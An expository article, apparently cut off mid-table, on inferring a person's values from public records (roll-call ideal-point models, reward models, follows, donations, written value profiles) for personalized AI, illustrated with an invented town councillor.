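# Estimating a person's values from public behavior for personalized AI

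## The task: from a public record to a model of what a person wants

Estimating a person's values from public behavior means inferring what they want from acts that anyone can look up, such as votes, donations, signed petitions and posts. Political scientists have worked on the problem for four decades, mostly with legislators, who vote often and on the same questions as their colleagues. AI developers came to it later, because an assistant that serves many people has to answer some of them differently from others. Public behavior is one possible basis for deciding how, though its reliability is disputed.

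### A councillor and a referendum

Ruth Calder is an invented town councillor. Her public record (her documented acts and statements) contains seven council votes, three petitions, four donations and about sixty posts. On the council she voted to allow apartments beside the railway station, add a bus lane, raise the library budget and install police cameras. She voted against a property-tax cut, a parking garage and the sale of part of a park. Before she ran for office, she signed petitions to protect a wetland, keep a small school open and give the town a veto over a state highway. Two donations went to candidates of her party, one to a food bank and one to a river trust. Most of the posts announce events, and a few complain about rents.

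Ruth's state is about to hold a referendum on whether towns must permit apartment buildings near stations even where the local plan forbids them. Her party supports the measure. She asks her AI assistant how she should vote. It can give answer A, which recommends voting yes, citing rents, or answer B, which recommends voting no, citing a town's right to make its own plans. The station vote and the posts about rents favor A, while the highway petition favors B.

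To choose well, the assistant needs a value profile, which is any summary of Ruth's values that can be used to predict her choices. The profile could be a paragraph of text. Political scientists usually prefer numbers, which they get from roll calls, legislative votes in which a clerk records each member's choice by name. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) analyzes these votes with a spatial model, in which people tend to choose the option nearer to their ideal point. A person's ideal point is the position they most prefer on one or more axes, and dimensionality is the number of axes needed to describe how people's preferences differ.

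All nine councillors backed the library budget, so that vote doesn't help to locate Ruth relative to the rest. The vote on the station apartments does, because they passed five to four with the council split along its usual line. A vote's discrimination parameter measures how strongly it separates people at different positions on an axis. Legislative scholars have enough data to lose a few uninformative votes. For the 106th US House of Representatives alone, Clinton and colleagues had 444,326 individual decisions, roughly a thousand per member, while Ruth has ten.

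Ruth voted for the police cameras, although her usual allies all voted against them. Perhaps she has an idiosyncratic preference, a stable view on one issue that nobody could predict from her other views. Or perhaps she would have voted differently a month later, in which case the vote reflects response instability, the variation in a person's answers to a repeated question. We can't tell which from a single vote. Her station vote may have been sincere, meaning she preferred the apartments, or strategic, meaning she voted for the effect her vote would have, such as winning a colleague's support for the bus lane.

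One way to check a profile is to see whether it predicts a held-out choice, meaning one that wasn't used to fit it. With ten acts this check is weak, because guessing by coin flip would get eight or more right about one time in eighteen.

### How comparisons train a reward model

A system still has to use a person's profile to choose between answer A and answer B. Most current systems do this with a reward model, which scores AI responses by how much it predicts people will prefer them. Developers use the scores to train or steer an AI. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the usual procedure, in which people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then fine-tune the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model works from an embedding, the list of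 numbers a model uses to represent a text.

The link between scores and comparisons is almost always the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 69% of the time. Training minimizes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.37. If the rater chose B, it is 1.17, and the correction to the scores is more than twice as large.

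The 69% depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would yield the same figure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences, and its product as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. Ruth's 1.2 for answer A has no meaning by itself, and comparing it with her neighbor's score would be a mistake.

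### What one model for everyone loses

The r in the formula is the same function for every user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the problem this causes. If one user prefers a formal response to a casual one and another prefers the reverse, a shared model fits both by scoring the two responses about equally, which satisfies neither user.

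Unequal group sizes make the problem worse for the minority. Suppose 70 of every 100 users firmly prefer answer A and 30 firmly prefer B. The best-fitting single model treats this disagreement between people as noise in one person's judgment. It scores A higher than B by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and predicts a 70% chance of A for every user. An assistant that always gives the higher-scoring answer will give everyone A, and will be wrong for the same 30 people each time.

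The shared model may not even find the answer that is best on average. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) explains that the curve σ flattens out, so strong preferences count for less than they should. If three users prefer A by 1 point and a fourth prefers B by 5, the average user is half a point better off with B. But each of the three chooses A 73% of the time, the fourth almost never does, and A wins 55% of the comparisons overall. One comparison from each of a million such users would still put A ahead. Repeating the same comparison with the same user fixes the problem, and Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats required grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit between any two options. But repeats are scarce. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where visitors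 vote between the answers of two AI models, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. A council offers even fewer, since Ruth voted on the station only once.

Datasets that drop the raters' names also lose track of which preferences belong to the same person. If half the raters prefer A to B, and half prefer C to D, the people who prefer A may be the same people who prefer C, or they may be the ones who prefer D. The percentages are the same either way. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same totals. The right mixture is therefore not identified, meaning that even unlimited anonymous comparisons would not single it out. A public record has an advantage here because it links each person's choices to their name.

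A personalized reward model's scores depend on which user is asking. In a common design, each user gets separate weights on scoring functions that all users share. Other designs, according to *Whose Values?* (2025), condition the model on a written profile. Either way, part of the model, called the population direction, is the same for all users. It covers preferences that nearly everyone has, such as wanting an answer to be on topic. A model can therefore predict many of Ruth's choices without capturing anything specific to her. There is little data for learning more about each user. Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per user in PRISM, a standard dataset of this kind.

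### Predicting an act, recovering a preference, serving an interest

Someone modeling Ruth might want to predict her next public act, infer the preference behind her acts, or work out what is good for her. A model can do one of these well and still fail at the others.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the gap between behavior and preference with an imaginary pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist corn chips, so she has limited how many she eats by buying small bags. The pantry predicts her eating very well but orders large bags, and she eats more chips than she wants to. More data of the same kind would improve the prediction without revealing her preference, because inferring a preference from behavior requires some theory of how mental states produce behavior.

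They also discuss an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that ranks posts in a user's feed placed posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in the content. When asked, the same users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends showed no such pattern, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan attribute the difference to people choosing friends more deliberately than they choose posts. By that reasoning, Ruth's council votes should be fairly deliberate, and her likes and hurried posts less so. But her party watches how she votes, so her votes may reflect party pressure as well as her own values.

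The referendum shows the difference between predicting Ruth's public acts and knowing what she wants, because the ballot is secret. A model might predict her public acts very well by learning that she votes with her party. That would be useful to a lobbyist, but it would not tell the assistant what she wants when she votes in private.

Recovering the preference is harder. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), points out that many different sets of goals would make the same observed behavior optimal, so any inference from behavior depends on contestable assumptions about how rational people are. Behavior is also reliable evidence only about situations people have faced. Ruth, for example, has never had to vote on a rule that would override her own council. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) adds that "preference" is ambiguous,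 and distinguishes the preferences people state, the preferences that best explain their behavior, and the "deep" preferences that would best satisfy their underlying values and commitments.

A model of what Ruth prefers may not capture what is in her interests. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal in behavior are not enough for alignment, partly because people may click on things that don't benefit them. They may also choose AI responses that don't benefit them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a good stand-in for what will benefit them over time. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. *Position: We Need Large Language Models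 Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes that providers offer at least one opt-in mode that optimizes for users' long-term well-being.

The opt-in matters. Suppose Ruth owns a flat that would lose value if the referendum passed. She may still want it to pass, and an assistant that quietly steered her toward voting no would be substituting its judgment for hers on a political question. The case for looking beyond a person's preferences is stronger with addiction or debt. But an assistant that did so would need a standard of well-being, which somebody would have to supply and defend because a list of votes and donations doesn't contain one.

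So a personalized AI needs to know the preference behind the acts, at least for choices like Ruth's. Prediction tests whether the AI has found that preference, and the person's interests limit when the AI should act on it. The preference should also be current. Ruth signed the highway petition before she had ever sat through a planning meeting, so her view may have changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that a system which learns only from past preferences gives no weight to the person's future self. In its simulations, stronger anchoring to the past lowered the population's welfare, though faster updating may offset some of the damage.

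### Asking Ruth and looking her up

The assistant could ask. Elicited evidence is what a person gives an AI on request, such as ratings, answers to questions, or choices between two drafts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let users of a social media feed set how much each basic value on a list should count in the ranking. The alternative is to learn those weights from behavior. Asking has large advantages because the assistant can choose the question that matters and rephrase it if the answer is unclear.

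However, *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that users often struggle to state their needs or motives even when asked, so it relies on observation. Twelve participants let a system watch their computer use for at least four days. The system inferred their motives and proposed actions, which they rated as better at addressing their underlying needs, with no loss of immediate usefulness. This is encouraging for inference from behavior, but the behavior was private, dense and recent, and the participants were there to correct the system.

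A public record has none of these features. Ruth did not choose the council's agenda, and the assistant cannot add an item to it. Her acts concern policies, whereas the comparisons that train reward models concern the wording and content of responses, so another step must connect them. Most importantly, she acted in front of voters, colleagues and donors. Clinton (2012), in *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics*, warns that a legislator's estimated ideal point may mix personal preferences with those of constituents and with outside pressure, and suggests that similar problems may arise with speeches and campaign contributions. Elicited evidence can also involve performance. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies users who give up short-term rewards to teach an algorithm what they really want. But unlike answers to a questionnaire,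 Ruth's donation cost her money, and she made it without an AI in mind.

### Three views of the record

On the shared-dimensions view, people differ mainly along a few axes that apply to the whole population, so a modest number of informative choices is enough to place a person. On the individual-description view, much of what a person wants is idiosyncratic, and a profile has to describe it issue by issue or in words. On the public-positions view, the record is evidence of the positions a person takes in front of an audience, which may not match what that person wants.

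Each has serious support. Clinton and colleagues correctly classify 89.9% of individual votes in the 106th House with a single axis. Broockman (2015) argues in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* that, for ordinary citizens, such scores measure how consistently liberal or conservative their views are and do not summarize the policies they want. Clinton's warning about pressure applies to any profile based on public acts, whether it is a set of scores or a written description.

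The views differ on four points. The first is identification, or whether any number of votes and posts could separate Ruth's own wishes from her party's demands. The second is dimensionality. A one-axis model treats her vote for the police cameras as an error, while an issue-by-issue model treats it as information about her. The third is strategic behavior, which is noise that averages out over many votes if the shared-dimensions view is right, but a permanent part of the measurement if the public-positions view is. The fourth is the prediction of unseen choices, including the referendum. An axis fitted to the council predicts that Ruth will vote yes with her party. An individual description of Ruth would have to weigh the highway petition against the rents. Under the public-positions view, her record can be used to predict what she will announce, but not how she will vote.

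## First view: a few shared dimensions place a person well

Anyone who knows that a member of the US Congress favors a higher minimum wage can guess that member's likely position on other issues, such as health care funding and missile construction. Politicians' answers to these questions tend to go together, even though logic doesn't connect them. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, used this pattern to measure politicians' positions. If positions on many issues move together, one or two numbers can summarize them, and an analyst can estimate those numbers from almost any large set of contested votes. Their model covered nearly every recorded vote in Congress from 1789 to 1985, or 10,428,617 individual choices. A single axis accounted for about 80% of the choices, and a second for about 3% more.

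If a few shared dimensions describe Ruth Calder's values well, ten of her acts might be enough for an assistant to estimate her position on them, because the acts of thousands of other people define what each dimension means.

### From distance to probability

Suppose the nine councillors stand on a line, with higher numbers for those who want more building and more public spending. The two possible results of the station vote have places on the line as well. Let p be the position of the "yes" outcome, q the position of the "no" outcome, and x Ruth's ideal point. Clinton and colleagues assume that a legislator's utility, the value she puts on an outcome, falls with the square of its distance from her ideal point. They add a random error to each utility for everything the line leaves out:

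U(yes) = −(x − p)² + e₁

U(no) = −(x − q)² + e₂

Ruth votes yes if U(yes) is larger. Expanding the squares produces the same x² in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

U(yes) − U(no) = 2(p − q)x − (p² − q²) + (e₁ − e₂)

The errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and so does the difference between them. Call the standard deviation of that difference s, and write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Dividing everything by s gives the probability of a yes vote:

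P(yes) = Φ(βx − α), where β = 2(p − q)/s and α = (p² − q²)/s.

Suppose the apartments are at p = 1, the existing car park is at q = 0, and s is 2. Then β is 1 and α is 0.5. If Ruth's ideal point is 1, she votes yes with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. A colleague at −0.5 has a 16% chance of voting yes. A colleague at 0.5 is equally likely to vote either way, because 0.5 is the vote's cutpoint, the position where both outcomes are equally appealing. The cutpoint equals α/β, which simplifies to (p + q)/2, the midpoint between the two outcomes.

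β is the discrimination parameter. It grows as the outcomes move apart and shrinks as the noise increases, and a β of zero means that a councillor's position on the line has no bearing on the vote. Its sign shows which side "yes" is on. For the parking garage or the tax cut, β would probably be negative, since the councillors at the low end of the line are the ones who vote yes. α sets how hard it is to get a yes from anybody. Raising it lowers the probability of a yes vote at every position.

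Educational testers used this formula long before political scientists borrowed it. In their two-parameter model, x is a student's ability, β is how sharply a question separates strong students from weak ones, and α is the question's difficulty. Testers mainly study the questions, so that they can make different versions of an exam comparable, while scholars of Congress mainly study the people. A negative β is harmless in a legislature, but it would worry a tester because it would mean that better students get the question wrong more often. Replacing the bell curve with a slightly different error distribution turns Φ into the logistic curve σ, which reward models also use to link scores to comparisons.

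### Estimating people and votes together

Unlike an examiner, who has an answer key, a roll call analyst has to work out both the people's positions and the votes' properties from the same table of yeses and noes. With one axis, each legislator adds one unknown and each vote adds two. The 106th House of Representatives, with 440 members and 1,073 contested votes, has 2,586 unknowns and about 170 recorded decisions per unknown. Ruth's council, with nine members and six contested votes, has 21 unknowns and at most 54 decisions in total.

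If the ideal points were known, an ordinary regression of each vote on them would give β and α for that vote. A similar regression would give each person's ideal point if β and α were known for every vote. Both of the leading methods therefore start from a rough guess and alternate between estimating the ideal points and estimating β and α.

Poole and Rosenthal's method is called NOMINATE, for Nominal Three-Step Estimation. Poole, Lewis and colleagues describe a widely used version in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*. The program first holds the legislators' positions fixed and searches for the pair of outcome positions that makes each observed vote most probable. Next, it holds the outcome positions fixed and adjusts the legislators' positions. Third, it adjusts the overall signal-to-noise ratio. It repeats these steps until each set of estimates correlates at 0.99 or better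 with the set from the previous cycle.

The Bayesian method of Clinton and colleagues draws values at random instead of searching for the best ones. For every decision, the computer draws a value for U(yes) − U(no), which must be positive if the legislator voted yes and negative if she voted no. A regression on those values gives a range of plausible β and α for each vote, and the computer draws from that range. A second regression does the same for the ideal points. After many thousands of rounds, the saved draws show how probable each position is, given the votes. Half a million rounds for the 106th Senate took just over three hours on an early-2000s desktop computer.

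These draws make it easy to estimate the probability of almost any statement about the legislators. Susan Collins was the median member of the 106th Senate in 98% of the draws. The 33rd senator from the left, who could decide whether Congress overrode a veto, was much harder to identify because 22 senators had a noticeable chance of holding that rank. Clinton and colleagues could still estimate the 33rd senator's position on the axis quite precisely. Many senators were bunched together there, so small errors in position changed their order.

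The two methods also assume different shapes for utility. NOMINATE uses a bell-shaped curve that flattens out far from the ideal point. Poole and Rosenthal explain that a liberal such as Ted Kennedy might therefore see little difference between two conservative proposals, even if Jesse Helms, a conservative, saw a large one. Under the other method, which uses squared distance, Kennedy would care a great deal about which proposal passed. In practice the choice rarely matters. On the 106th House, the two sets of ideal points correlate at 0.996. Clinton and Jackman (2009), in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, agree with NOMINATE's developers that the estimates almost always coincide, and that differences typically appear at the extremes. Both methods need a convention for the scale, because votes determine only relative positions. A common one sets the ideal points' mean to 0 and standard deviation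 to 1.

### How well one axis fits Congress

Clinton and colleagues calculated their 89.9% figure for the 106th House, which sat in 1999 and 2000, from every roll call that wasn't unanimous. They counted a decision as correctly classified if the model gave the member's actual choice a probability above one half. The single axis also separated members on 1,007 of the 1,073 votes. Only two of the other 66 were closer than 60 to 40, so almost every close vote divided the House along the same line.

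The 89.9% figure measures how well the model fits the decisions it was estimated from, not how well it forecasts new ones. Clinton and Jackman say that neither method can predict outside the sample. The obstacle is that a new vote's α and β are unknown, but they can be estimated if some people declare their positions early. Poole and Rosenthal report that the announced positions of Judiciary Committee members would have been enough to predict the Senate's 1987 vote on Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. An assistant could use other politicians' declared positions to place Ruth's referendum on the axis in the same way.

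Even as a measure of fit, the figure needs a baseline. Many votes are lopsided, and someone who guessed that every member voted with the larger side would often be right. Over the first 99 Houses, Poole and Rosenthal found that this guess was right 66.7% of the time on average, against 84.3% for their first axis. They express such a gain as a proportional reduction in error:

PRE = 1 − (the model's errors)/(votes cast on the smaller side)

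For those averages, the reduction in error is 1 − 15.7/33.3, or 0.53, so the axis removes a little over half of the simple guess's errors. If the 106th House had the same baseline, its 89.9% accuracy would mean a reduction of 0.70.

By the same arithmetic, a fairly high rate of correct classification can be only a modest improvement on guessing. In the 90th Senate, which sat in 1967 and 1968, one axis classifies 80.45% of votes correctly, but Poole and colleagues put the reduction in error at only 0.349. The larger side must have supplied about 70% of the votes, so the axis did about ten points better than guessing that everyone voted with the larger side. Voteview's *Optimal Classification Scores* (2015) applies a related method to both chambers from 1789 onward, using two axes and 15.7 million choices.

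| Votes | Axes | Larger-side guess | Model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 99 Houses, average | 1 | 66.7% | 84.3% | 0.53 |
| 90th Senate | 1 | about 70% | 80.45% | 0.349 |
| Both chambers since 1789 | 2 | about 66.5% | 88.0% | 0.642 |

For personalization, how well a model fits a single person matters more than its average fit. Voteview, the site that publishes NOMINATE scores, uses Representative Callahan's record in the 106th House as an example. The model classified 772 of his 842 votes correctly, or 92%. He voted yes 61% of the time, so always guessing yes would have produced 328 mistakes, compared with the model's 70.

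If the spatial model is roughly right, its mistakes should be most common among legislators near the cutpoint, who have little reason to prefer either side, and rare among those far from it. Poole and Rosenthal find this pattern in the Senate's votes on the Panama Canal treaty in 1978 and on science funding in 1981.

Their best evidence that the axis is shared across subjects comes from the 95th House, where they divided 1,540 votes by topic and estimated members' positions separately for each group of votes. The distances between members correlated at around 0.9 across most of the groups, and at 0.7 to 0.8 when one of the groups was foreign and defense policy. Political scientists still dispute how many axes a full description needs, but votes on one subject, such as welfare, clearly helped to place members on another, such as how government should be run.

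Positions also last. Since the Second World War, changes in congressional voting have come almost entirely from new members replacing old ones. Some legislators do change, such as Senator Richard Schweiker, who went from weak liberal to strong conservative after Ronald Reagan chose him as a running mate in 1976. But for most, a vote from ten years ago is still good evidence of where they stand. If Ruth is like them, the assistant can use her old petitions along with her recent votes.

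### Which acts are on record, and how many

Fisher information measures how much an act can reveal about a person's position. Suppose the analyst already knows α and β for each act, because many other people have faced the same choice. With z = βx − α, and φ(z) for the height of the bell curve at z, one act carries information

I = β²φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))].

The information from separate acts adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ideal point is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

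If β is 1, an act whose cutpoint is exactly at Ruth's ideal point has a z of 0 and carries information of 0.637. Twenty such acts give a total of 12.7 and a standard error of about 0.28. If she was instead 98% likely to say yes to each of the twenty acts, z is about 2, each act carries only 0.131, and the standard error is about 0.62. It would take 97 of these more predictable acts to match the precision of the first twenty.

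Suppose ideal points in the population follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and Ruth's estimate is exactly average. With the twenty evenly balanced acts, her 95% interval runs from about the 29th percentile to the 71st. With the twenty predictable ones, it runs from the 11th to the 89th, which rules out very little. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 630 perfectly balanced acts, and hardly anyone outside a legislature leaves a record that large.

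Even the 0.62 is optimistic. A person who is 98% likely to say yes each time has a better than 60% chance of saying yes all twenty times. If she does, her votes place her above the cutpoints but set no upper limit, so the best-fitting ideal point is infinite. Clinton and Jackman acknowledge this problem for legislators with extreme voting histories. A Bayesian analyst gets a finite estimate by adding a prior, an assumption about where people usually stand, but with such a one-sided record the estimate depends heavily on that prior.

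So which acts are on record matters as much as how many there are. Ruth's gift to the food bank probably adds little more information than her library vote, because people all along the line give to food banks. The station vote could add more than those two acts and several of her posts combined. Discrimination matters even more than balance, since information rises with the square of β. Five balanced acts with a β of 2 provide as much information as twenty with a β of 1.

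A record full of easily predicted acts gives a model high accuracy but only a vague estimate of the person's position. The acts that reveal most about her position are the ones the model predicts worst, because when her ideal point is at an act's cutpoint, even an exact estimate of that point gives a forecast of only 50%. Anyone who reports that a model predicts 95% of Ruth's acts should also report how many of them could have gone either way.

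A lopsided vote can still help locate people near the extremes. If 95 senators vote yes and five vote no, the cutpoint lies far out at one end, and the vote helps distinguish the most extreme senators from those with firm but less extreme positions. Poole and colleagues therefore advise against dropping every vote with a minority below 10%, and their default cutoff is 2.5%. The Bayesian estimates for the 106th House use more of the lopsided votes than NOMINATE does, and they spread the most liberal Democrats further apart.

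This arithmetic treats α and β as known, but an analyst normally has to estimate them from the same votes, and errors in those estimates make the ideal points less certain. Early versions of NOMINATE calculated standard errors as if the estimated vote parameters were exact, a shortcut that Poole and Rosenthal themselves called invalid. The usual remedy is the bootstrap, in which the computer simulates new votes from the fitted model, re-estimates everything, and records how far the ideal points move. For the 90th Senate, fifty repetitions took 61 minutes on an ordinary computer of the late 2000s.

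Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, offer a faster way to compute standard errors for ideal points. They treat the vote parameters as random draws from a bell curve and introduce an extra random variable for each decision, which makes the logistic formula much easier to average over. The standard errors then come from the curvature of the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed votes as a function of the ideal points. On congressional data, they closely match the bootstrap's and require much less computation. An older shortcut gives wrong standard errors because it replaces the likelihood with a simpler lower bound, whose curvature can be quite different. Valid standard errors would let an assistant identify when a record contains too little information to act on. However, they assume that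 the spatial model is correct, so they don't account for the risk that Ruth's votes depend on something other than her place on the line.

### Follows and donations

Most people never cast a recorded vote, but many of them choose whom to follow online. Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, assumes that users of Twitter (now X) prefer to follow political accounts close to their own position. Following takes up attention, which is scarce, so the choice costs something, though less than a donation does. In his model,

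P(follow) = σ(a + b − c(x − z)²),

where x is the user's position and z the account's. The term a stands for the account's popularity, b for the user's interest in politics, and c for how much distance matters. If a + b is 0 and c is 1, a user follows an account at her own position with probability 50%, an account one unit away with probability 27%, and an account two units away with probability 2%.

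The formula differs from the one for votes because not following someone is ambiguous. A councillor has to vote yes or no, but a user who doesn't follow a senator may dislike her or may never have heard of her. The popularity and interest terms account for some of that ambiguity. Without them, the model would treat not following an obscure member of Congress as a sign of disagreement.

Barberá first estimated the positions of 318 American political accounts, including those of politicians and news outlets, from 10,000 users who each followed at least ten of them. Then he held the accounts' positions fixed and placed each of 301,537 users separately. This second step resembles the example with known α and β, and it is the most attractive feature of this view for personalization. Calibrating the acts takes data from a large population, but it only has to be done once. After that, placing one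 more person requires only that person's own record.

The results agree well with other evidence. For members of Congress, the positions estimated from their followers correlate with those estimated from their votes at 0.94 in the House and 0.95 in the Senate. Among ordinary users, the median position in each state correlates at 0.88 with how liberal opinion is in that state and at 0.79 with Barack Obama's share of the 2012 vote, which suggests that the estimates reflect ideology more than party loyalty. But these users were not typical, because Barberá kept only active accounts that followed at least three of the 318 political accounts and had mentioned a presidential candidate several times before the 2012 election. Fewer than 1% of the accounts that followed any of the 318 qualified.

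Follows can also mislead about famous people. Some opponents follow a president to keep an eye on him, and a model that treats each follow as a sign of similar views will shift him toward the center even if his own views stay the same. A joint model can help by using text as well as follows to place politicians and ordinary users on one line. It treats the words in people's posts as further items, each with its own discrimination parameter. Ruth's sixty posts could then contribute to her estimate, though most of them announce events.

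The political scientist Adam Bonica uses campaign contributions in much the same way, assuming that donors give to candidates near their own position. Donors who support candidates in several states let him compare legislators who have never voted on the same bill. Barberá used contributions to check his Twitter estimates. He matched 2,707 users to their donation records and found that 98% of those to the left of the median had given to Democrats and 90% of those to the right had given to Republicans. His estimates correlate with Bonica's at 0.80.

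However, the Twitter positions distinguish Democrats from Republicans more easily than they distinguish members of the same party. Within each party, the correlation between the Twitter positions and the voting positions of members of Congress falls to 0.61 for Democrats and 0.55 for Republicans, so the follower data account for only about a third of the variation. Similarly, Ruth's two donations to her party's candidates distinguish her from the other party's supporters but hardly at all from her own party's. Her party already backs the referendum, and the assistant needs to know whether Ruth is one of the members who disagree.

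## Second view: each person needs a description of their own

Two people can share a score in the middle of an axis and agree on almost nothing. One may want small adjustments to every existing policy, while the other wants free health care for all and a ban on abortion. Broockman calls people like the second ideologically mixed rather than moderate, and compares a voter with one extreme liberal view and one extreme conservative view to a legislator who is mildly conservative on both issues. A scale built from yes-or-no answers places the voter in the middle and the legislator as far to the right as the scale goes, although the legislator is more moderate on each issue.

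A middling score also gives an assistant poor predictions. For someone with mixed views, the spatial model will produce many forecasts near 50%, even on questions about which she has no doubt. Twelve yes-or-no issues allow 4,096 combinations of answers. A single axis without errors allows only 13, because twelve cutpoints divide a line into thirteen stretches and everyone in a stretch answers alike. The model has to treat the other 4,083 as errors. More axes would permit more combinations, but Broockman objects to any number of them because he rejects the assumption that people have no views on separate policies beyond what their ideology implies.

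He also imagines a district with five voters and five issues. Suppose each voter is liberal on three issues and conservative on two, in different combinations, so that three of the five voters take the liberal side of each issue. A representative who follows the majority casts five liberal votes and scores as more liberal than every one of her constituents. To match their scores, she would have to vote against the majority on two issues, no matter which. An assistant that acted for a user by matching the user's score could likewise make the right number of liberal choices but on the wrong issues.

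*Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan, 2026) makes the wider case, using repeated surveys of the same people in Britain. It compares three accounts of voters. The "ideological voter" account is close to the shared-dimensions view. The "innocent voter" account holds that most people have no real opinion on most issues, and that their survey answers are unstable or copied from their party. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan defend the "idiosyncratic voter" account, which holds that people form real opinions on different sets of issues, often in combinations that ideology doesn't explain, and that these opinions affect how they vote. They accept that the other two accounts each explain important parts of the evidence. Their concession to the innocent voter account is the bigger problem for anyone building profiles, because a detailed description of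 an opinion that changes every month is of little use.

The argument applies less to Ruth Calder than to her neighbors, since Broockman finds that a point on a scale summarizes politicians' views fairly well. Still, her vote for the police cameras doesn't fit the scale.

A record of someone's opinions on individual issues will rarely include the issue that comes up next. A description in words might fill that gap. If Ruth's profile includes her view that towns should control their own planning, a language model can apply that view to a referendum proposed after she signed the highway petition.

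### Compressing a person into a paragraph

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, built such descriptions with two language models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads a set of questions with one person's answers and writes a short account of the values that would explain those answers. The decoder reads that account and a new question, and gives a probability for each possible answer. It never gets the person's earlier answers, so the account is its only information about the person.

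They trained only the decoder and left the encoder to follow written instructions. If they had trained both, the two models might have settled on wording that predicted answers for reasons no human reader could follow. To check that the profiles meant what they appeared to mean, they gave another language model two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. They trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the other half. As with Barberá's Twitter estimates, adding a new person requires only that person's own record.

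To measure how much a profile contributes, they trained a second decoder that received no information about the person. The usable information in a profile is the difference between the two decoders' average losses on held-out answers:

usable information = loss without the profile − loss with the profile

Suppose the uninformed decoder gives Ruth's actual answer a probability of 0.50, for a loss of 0.69. With her profile, the probability rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51. With her raw past answers instead, the probability is 0.64 and the loss is 0.45. The profile reduces the loss by 0.18 and the raw answers reduce it by about 0.25, so the profile keeps 74% of the usable information in the raw answers.

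On their four large datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of what the raw answers offer. The datasets covered US political opinions, hate speech, the toxicity of chatbot conversations and moral judgments, although the "raters" in the last were abstract values and duties, not people. The raw answers may themselves offer little. In Ruth's example, they raise the probability only from 0.50 to 0.64.

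Profiles also carried more information than demographic details in four of the five datasets that recorded them. The exception was the political survey, where the demographics included party affiliation. This matters for anyone modeling a councillor, because on political questions a person's party and background were a better guide than a paragraph about her values.

Another experiment favors the shared-dimensions view, at least for politics. Sorensen and colleagues replaced the individual profiles with a small set of ready-made ones and assigned each person to the one that fit best. On the political survey and the toxicity ratings, eight of these profiles predicted about as well as a separate profile for everyone. One political group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the encoder had no access to those labels. Eight profiles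 were much less adequate for hate speech and moral judgments. The political result could mean that people fall into a few groups, or that the individual profiles captured little beyond group membership because the encoder lost the individual detail in the raw answers.

Sorensen and colleagues warn that when several values would explain the same answers, the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. Ruth's highway petition could come from a belief in local self-government or from a dislike of traffic, and only the first is relevant to the referendum. They also leave open how a decoder handles a profile whose values conflict. Ruth's profile would have this problem if it mentioned both high rents and a town's right to plan.

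### Personas from a few comparisons

Developers often have only a few comparisons from each user, and these don't show whether the user liked the chosen response's content or just its layout. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) address this in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* by guessing at users' reasons and testing the guesses.

First, a language model reads two responses that a user has compared, predicts which one the user chose, and explains why. If the prediction is wrong, the program discards the explanation. The program makes ten attempts with different samples of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other comparisons by the same user. Next, the model uses that set to write a persona, a short description of the user. Finally, the program repeats the first step with the persona added, to find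 the past comparisons that work best as examples. The persona and examples then go into the instructions for a language model that judges new pairs of responses.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LM Arena, and 723 participants in PRISM. They chose comparisons on which AI judges disagreed. With the largest model they tried, the accuracy was:

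| Information available | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
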